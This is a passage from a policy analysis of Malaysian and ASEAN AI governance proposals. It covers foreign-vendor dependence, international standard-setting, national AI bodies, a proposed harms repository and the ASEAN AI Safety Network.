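The outlook for poorer members is less bleak than the research figures suggest, because a regulator can work with a small team, legal powers and access to other people's tests, even without a national AI industry. A poorer state could begin with the kind of comparison that would expose the bank's bias and borrow expertise for the rest, which is why Khoo wants a regional network. Borrowed tests have limits, however, because a chatbot that behaves well in English may not do so in Lao or Khmer, and someone who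 speaks the language has to check.

### Dependence on American and Chinese suppliers

Expertise is of limited use if the information is held by a company that the regulator has no power over. Said illustrates the problem with two Malaysian language models. A local start-up developed MaLLaM, the Malaysia Large Language Model, for the country's languages, but trained it on chips from the American company Nvidia and on cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. NurAI's makers adapted a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Said, citing the China Media Project, writes that NurAI's answers can follow Chinese official narratives unless someone corrects them.

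MaLLaM and NurAI carry different risks. MaLLaM's developers chose its training data, so American suppliers do not determine its answers, but those suppliers could raise prices or withdraw service, and the American government could restrict exports. NurAI's developers can keep running DeepSeek's model whatever the company does, because DeepSeek lets others download and modify it, but they cannot easily remove the slant it acquired in training. NurAI may even be easier to audit, because a Malaysian laboratory can run the underlying model on its own machines and test it at length, which the owner of a closed American model need not allow.

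Dependence on foreign vendors limits what a regulator can enforce. Malaysia's central bank can give orders to a bank it licenses, but the bank can demand from its foreign vendor only what their contract provides. If the vendor refuses to open its model to testing, the regulator can forbid the bank to use the model, but that threat is weak when every alternative comes from another foreign company with the same policy. The government also wants these companies to invest in Malaysia. Said puts planned investment by Amazon, Microsoft and Google at RM49.1 billion, some of it running to 2038, and observes that trade priorities shape Malaysia's choices on AI governance.

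Indonesia's experience shows where a government still has leverage. In the same collection, Fitriani and Pieter Pandie describe how authorities found people using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual deepfakes without consent. Indonesia had no AI law, but it blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access only after X committed to safeguards. It had leverage because the harm was visible, the country could do without Grok and its market was large. None of these conditions apply to Huawei, the Chinese company that supplies nearly 70% of the core infrastructure of Indonesia's telecommunications operators. The government cannot shut down that infrastructure to win a dispute over audits.

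Law can narrow the gap a little by giving officials someone to send orders to. Said notes that Malaysia's data protection act requires companies to appoint a data protection officer, and Vietnam's AI law requires foreign suppliers of high-risk systems to have a local contact point. Officials still need the expertise to judge the replies they receive.

Said favours engagement with both China and the United States, in line with Malaysia's policy of "active non-alignment". China is Malaysia's largest trading partner. American companies have invested heavily in Malaysia's semiconductor industry, and the United States is its third-largest market for chip exports. Choosing one side would be expensive, and having two sources of technology gives Malaysia some protection if either cuts it off. It is uncertain how long Malaysia can keep working with both. In their introduction, Nachiappan and Dandy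 Rafitrandi warn that export controls, limits on computing power and scrutiny of "trusted vendors" could force governments to choose.

Said also wants Malaysia to work with "like-minded countries" to agree on principles and strengthen their negotiating position. A company can refuse one small market more easily than several that make the same demand. But she does not name the countries, and the nearest candidates compete with Malaysia for the same investment. If Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore all required vendors to open their models to testing, the first to drop the requirement might win the next data centre. Shared principles would strengthen their position only if each government expected the others to keep to them.

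### Who writes the international rules

The same shortage of people and bargaining power affects who sets standards abroad. Said and Nabilah report that a UN advisory body found that seven countries were party to all seven international AI initiatives it sampled, while 118 were party to none. They conclude that Malaysia must build the capacity to represent itself.

The figures are correct. The excluded countries in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) include 44 of the 54 states in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 48 of the 54 in Africa, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states. The sample exaggerates the contrast between the seven countries that are party to all seven initiatives and the rest. Those countries are the members of the G7, a club of rich democracies, and only they could be party to all seven because one of the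 initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers. The advisory body also left out regional initiatives such as ASEAN's, and UN instruments such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Southeast Asia is not entirely excluded, since Indonesia is party to the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies.

Some of the initiatives, including the OECD's principles, are open to new adherents, but signing a finished text is different from helping to write it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI doubted that such openness would broaden representation fast enough. Influence is uneven within ASEAN too. According to the OECD, Singapore had signed five trade agreements with AI provisions by September 2025, and no other ASEAN member had signed any. All five are non-binding, but they give Singapore practice in negotiating on AI.

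Since the white paper, the UN has acted on two of the advisory body's main recommendations. An independent scientific panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chairs the panel. Days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the UN Secretary-General spoke of the billions of people still excluded from AI, according to Zhang's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the result as a forum for every state. Preparations for a second dialogue are under way.

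The 118 countries now have a forum, though the G7 and OECD can still write their own rules without them. Taking part requires specialists whom a small government may also need at home. The panel offers more direct help because its assessments are available to governments that cannot produce their own. It warns that by the time evidence of a harm is clear, it may be too late to act, a problem that is worst for the states Khoo describes. A global assessment can warn their officials of a danger early, but they will still have to check for themselves whether a particular bank's model is wrongly rejecting people.

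## What it recommends: national bodies and an ASEAN safety network

When the white paper appeared in November 2024, nobody in Malaysia was clearly responsible for making such checks. Said and Nabilah could name six candidates just for recording AI harms, including the communications regulator, the technical agency CyberSecurity Malaysia and a university's AI faculty. At their workshop, poor communication between agencies got more votes than any other challenge in the group on institutions. Most of their four recommendations are meant to make someone clearly responsible for each job.

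### The national design

The first recommendation is a single policymaking body. It would review existing AI policies, set adoption targets for each sector, check whether retraining programmes work, and specify the data that agencies must share to fight scams. It might also run a flagship project, such as developing smart-home appliances. Sector regulators would write the guidelines for their own industries, because they know the companies and the risks.

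This body would have to both promote AI and limit its harms. A missed adoption target shows up in the next year's statistics, but a prevented harm does not show up at all, so the body's staff would have a reason to favour adoption. Said and Nabilah do not say how the body should settle such conflicts.

The second recommendation is to repair existing statutes before writing new ones, and to give developers a self-assessment toolkit modelled on Singapore's AI Verify.

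The third is a centre for data governance and ethics. Malaysia has several open-data portals, but researchers often cannot find the data they need, and some of it does not exist. Said and Nabilah suspect that the Official Secrets Act 1972 also makes officials wary of sharing data. The centre would study who owns data and how to protect privacy, and run a single data-sharing platform. They concede that the centre could be expensive and suggest a national data strategy as another option.

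The last proposal is for an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that would test AI systems and advise the government on their risks. Britain set up a separate organisation for this work, while Singapore gave it to a university. Malaysia's institute could start small by running a sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out systems before wide release, and could build on one that the science ministry had already launched. The institute would also manage the repository of AI harms. In their conclusion, Said and Nabilah ask for the safety institute "and/or" the data centre, so they would apparently accept just one.

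### From a fraud to a rule

Said and Nabilah want the repository to guide policy and sandbox tests to lead to safeguards, but they do not work through a case. Suppose a fraudster imitates a company director's face and voice on a video call and persuades an accountant to transfer RM200,000. Under their design, the case might proceed like this:

1. The company reports the fraud to its bank and the police. The bank can see where the money went, and the video platform can see which account made the call. They need permission to combine what they know, which is why the policymaking body would set the terms for sharing data on scams.
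2. The safety institute records the type of tool, the deception, the loss and the check that failed. One entry proves little, but a run of similar entries would show that finance staff trust video calls too much.
3. The institute tests in its sandbox whether detection software recognises such calls, and whether the banks' usual checks would have stopped the payment.
4. The policymaking body decides who should act. The central bank could make banks delay large transfers to new recipients until someone confirms them by another route. The communications regulator would deal with the platform.

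The first step is the weakest because a company that has lost money this way may prefer to keep quiet, and the white paper proposes no duty to report. It also sets no threshold for the number or severity of cases that should lead to a rule. The incident reporting planned under the AI Governance Bill could supply the missing reports.

It is also somewhat unclear what the repository would contain. Said and Nabilah suggest drawing on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository, which catalogues risks described in published work. Malaysian officials could learn from such a catalogue that deepfake fraud is possible, but they would need a record of actual incidents to learn how often it happens in Malaysia and which checks fail.

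### The lesson from cybersecurity

Said and Nabilah expect companies to share information because operators of critical infrastructure did so before the cabinet gave them binding duties in 2010. They conclude that trust should grow alongside regulation, because everyone who defends a network benefits from the others' warnings, and that the state needs its own technical experts. Malaysia got them through CyberSecurity Malaysia, which grew out of the state research body MIMOS, became a company limited by guarantee and is now under the Ministry of Digital.

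The comparison works well for the deepfake fraud, because banks lose money and customers to fraudsters and so have a reason to warn each other. It breaks down for the bank whose scoring model wrongly rejects applicants from certain districts, since that bank is causing the harm and would gain nothing by reporting it. Trust alone is unlikely to bring such cases into a repository. Even in cybersecurity, where the incentives were better, the cabinet made a security standard compulsory after only two years.

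### Khoo's plan for a regional network

In her article for ISIS Malaysia, Khoo argues that AI safety institutes reflect the priorities of the governments that set them up. The EU's office concentrates on regulatory oversight, while Singapore's institute is friendlier to business. Separate institutes across ASEAN would diverge in the same way, and the poorer members would struggle to staff theirs. She therefore prefers a network in which members pool money and expertise. It could develop tools to detect bias and agree on rules for sharing data and protecting intellectual property.

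A network still needs a few strong members. Singapore is far ahead in AI specialists, so it would probably do much of the testing, with Malaysia as host and most of the others as users. Laos or Cambodia would benefit, but only as long as the stronger members were willing to keep paying for work that mainly helps their neighbours.

Khoo proposes three phases:

1. Members agree on the network's scope, including definitions, guidelines, risk assessment and ethics.
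2. They build capacity and run pilot projects, so that the technological gap between them does not widen.
3. They settle a lasting network of governments and outside participants.

She gives no dates or budget, and does not mention that ASEAN had already done part of the first phase in the ASEAN Guide and its expansion. A more useful first task would be to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which the expansion left open. Otherwise, Malaysia might record the deepfake call as an AI incident while Thailand files it as ordinary fraud, and nobody could compare their figures. For the second phase, members could test one widely used chatbot in Malay, Thai and Khmer.

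Khoo also writes that Malaysia's National AI Office (NAIO), launched two months earlier, "must first solidify its domestic frameworks and expertise" to be a credible leader, although she adds that the network's success does not depend on NAIO alone. This condition is reasonable if Malaysia wants to direct the network's technical work, since other governments have little reason to take testing advice from an office that has done no testing. It matters less if Malaysia only hosts meetings and keeps the records.

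### The human rights commission as a model

For the third phase, Khoo points to the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR), which she describes as bringing government and civil society perspectives together. Its record does not support using it as a model. The commission began work in 2009. Each government appoints one representative, whom it can replace at any time, and the representatives decide by consensus. Indonesia and Thailand have sometimes chosen theirs through an open selection, but those representatives still answer to their governments. Civil society organisations can apply for a consultative relationship with the commission, but this gives them no vote.

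The ASEAN Human Rights Declaration of 2012, the commission's main text, is an example of consultation achieving little. The drafters kept the drafts from the public and met civil society groups late in the process, and many of those groups rejected the result. The commission also has no power under its terms of reference to investigate individual complaints.

An AI network on this model would let a consumer group report harm done by a chatbot, but the eleven governments could ignore the report. Khoo warns of conflicting interests and slow deliberation in a body with many kinds of participants, but the larger problem at AICHR has been that outsiders have no say in decisions. The network could partly avoid this problem by giving outsiders work that needs no government's approval, such as submitting incidents to a shared record or publishing test results under their own names.

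### What governments built, and who thought of it first

The order of events limits how much credit the institute can claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2024 | ISIS Malaysia and MyDIGITAL hold their workshop |
| 28 August 2024 | Malaysia's cabinet approves NAIO |
| November 2024 | The white paper recommends a single policymaking body and a safety institute |
| 12 December 2024 | The prime minister launches NAIO |
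| January 2025 | ASEAN's digital ministers endorse the safety network project |
| February 2025 | ISIS Malaysia publishes Khoo's article |
| 26 October 2025 | ASEAN's leaders adopt the declaration on the network |
| 28 July 2026 | The prime minister launches AI Malaysia, NAIO's permanent successor |
| 24 November 2026 | The Digital Minister says the safety institute is still in development |

The white paper recommended a coordinating body about three months after the government had decided to create one, based on the cabinet date in W.Media's *Malaysia’s National AI Office to be empowered on July 28* (2026). But the workshop came before the decision, and officials from the Ministry of Digital and MyDIGITAL attended it. Ideas from the workshop could have reached the cabinet, or officials could have brought a plan they already had to the workshop. There is no evidence that the institute's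 advice caused the decision.

Khoo did not originate the regional network either, since the ministers had endorsed it before she wrote, as MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) confirms. ISIS Malaysia's best claim to influence is the national safety institute, which the white paper proposed well before the government presented it with AI Malaysia in July 2026. But Britain, Japan, the United States and Singapore all had such bodies by 2024, so Malaysian officials could have found the idea elsewhere.

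### NAIO becomes a company

NAIO began inside MyDIGITAL. At the launch, MyDIGITAL's chief executive left open whether NAIO would later become a stand-alone agency or a statutory body with regulatory power, according to SoyaCincau (2024). Its tasks for the first 12 months included an AI action plan for 2026 to 2030, which the government unveiled in July 2026, about seven months late.

By then Malaysia had settled on a company, AI Malaysia Berhad, which GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* describes as a permanent corporation under the Ministry of Digital that builds on NAIO's functions. This gives Malaysia the single coordinator that Said and Nabilah wanted, but it also repeats the conflict in their design. MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026) says the company's job is to accelerate adoption across government, business and society while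 building public trust in AI, and that the Malaysia AI Safety Institute is one of its functions. If the institute found a serious fault in a system that AI Malaysia was promoting, its staff would have to report it to their own organisation.

A company can coordinate and advise, but it needs statutory authority to fine another company. According to Rahmat Lim, the consultation paper on the AI Governance Bill proposes a central AI authority that would work with existing sector institutions. This is close to the white paper's structure, with legal powers added. Making AI Malaysia that authority through Parliament would strengthen the case for a separate, independent safety institute.

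According to Xinhua, the Digital Minister told parliament in November 2026 that the safety institute would research and test AI risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for every sector that needs them. These tasks match most of what Said and Nabilah proposed.

The data centre has made less progress. The nearest step is the Data Sharing Act 2025, which helps federal agencies share data with one another but does not create the platform for researchers and companies that Said and Nabilah proposed.

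### ASEAN AI Safe

In their October 2025 declaration, the leaders created the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) but left its operating framework and funding to the digital ministers, and asked Malaysia to prepare a proposal. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes a voluntary, non-binding body that will share knowledge, coordinate research and support ASEAN's existing working group on AI governance. MyDIGITAL's chief executive told Gonzalez, in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*, that members would also gain a "better voice on the global stage".

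The declaration names civil society as a partner, according to CADE. Two days later, MyDIGITAL's announcement listed foreign governments, international organisations, industry and academia as expected partners, but not civil society. The omission may only be loose drafting, but given AICHR's history, civil society groups have reason to ask for a defined role before the ministers settle the framework.

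The launch date has slipped. In August 2025, ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, expected the network to be formally established by early 2026, according to Malay Mail (2025). In January 2026 the Digital Minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). Six months later, Kao said that ASEAN would formally establish the network before the end of the year (*SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). No launch, budget or staff numbers appear to have become public by early December.

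ASEAN has not followed the sequence Khoo recommended. It chose a host for the secretariat before announcing any pilots or common definitions, and when the leaders adopted the declaration, NAIO was still a temporary office inside another organisation. The delay has partly corrected this. If the network opens in 2027, its host country will at least have a permanent AI agency, and perhaps a working safety institute and an AI law.

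Researchers outside the institute also see a need for regional cooperation. In *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way*, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) draw on six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil society to recommend that ASEAN harmonise national approaches and cooperate on capacity, research and risk management. They also find that countries in the region still lack national plans for managing AI risks, which a regional secretariat could help draft but not adopt for them.

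### Three possible futures

An article from the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, asks whether ASEAN's voluntary approach can last. It is a separate analysis and not a statement of ISIS Malaysia's position. It treats voluntary principles as a possible stopgap that gives members time to build capacity, and describes three ways the region could develop:

- Consolidation, in which ASEAN's principles mature into common norms.
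- Fragmentation, in which members align with European, American or Chinese models.
- Hybridisation, in which ASEAN's framework mixes with outside approaches.

To make the principles effective, the article proposes national AI offices with funding and technical support, compatibility with global standards, and a regional review of whether members apply the principles consistently. Malaysia already has a national AI office. The review is the most important addition to the institute's ideas, because Khoo's plan has no way to check whether members do what they agreed to.

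Compatibility matters most to small firms. Suppose a Malaysian start-up sells loan-scoring software to banks in Malaysia, Vietnam and Singapore. The start-up pays for one assessment if all three countries accept the same test report, but for three if each country requires its own. A large foreign vendor can afford three assessments, but the start-up may not be able to. According to the Lowy article, micro, small and medium firms make up about 97% of ASEAN's businesses and nearly 45% of its GDP.

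So far the region looks most like the hybrid. Vietnam has passed a risk-based law, as the EU did, and Malaysia plans to do the same, while the ASEAN Guide remains the common voluntary text. Officials have also proposed working more closely with China. Kao told an audience in Shanghai that ASEAN and China could coordinate more closely on standards, cross-border data and safety norms. The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reports that Malaysia called in November for joint work on governance frameworks and safeguards.

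A hybrid approach can still fragment if each member combines its elements differently. The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a binding treaty that includes cooperation on AI, could help prevent this. Negotiators have finished the text, and as of July, ASEAN planned to sign it in November 2026. Whether it helps the start-up depends on whether members use it to recognise one another's tests.

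### Which proposals need enforcement powers

ASEAN AI Safe cannot punish a company for an unsafe AI system, and for now AI Malaysia cannot either. Some of the proposals could succeed without that power.

| Proposal | Could it work without enforcement powers? |
|---|---|
| Shared training, test methods and pilot projects | Yes, because members gain by taking part |
| Warnings about fraud | Largely, because banks are often victims too |
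| Safety tests of models that anyone can download | Yes |
| Safety tests of closed models | Only if the developer cooperates |
| A record of harms that companies cause themselves | Only in part, from victims and researchers |
| A regional review of members' progress | In part, because it can expose gaps but not close them |
| Minimum safety rules for companies | No |

As Said and Nabilah note, Britain's safety institute has no regulatory powers. Developers have still given it access to advanced models, but Malaysia has less to offer them in return. A regional network could ask for access on behalf of eleven countries and offer expert testing in languages such as Khmer or Lao, which developers find hard to do themselves. That may persuade a developer that wants customers in the region to share its chatbot, but it will not help much if the developer expects bad results.

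The regional review's usefulness would depend on who supplies the evidence. ASEAN's scorecard for its economic community relied heavily on governments' reports about themselves, which tend to count the measures adopted and include little evidence of whether they work. A review of AI governance could collect figures that are harder to embellish, such as how many systems each country's regulators tested in a year and how many they ordered companies to change. Publishing a zero would embarrass a government even if nobody could penalise it, but under ASEAN's rules every member would first have to agree to publish it.
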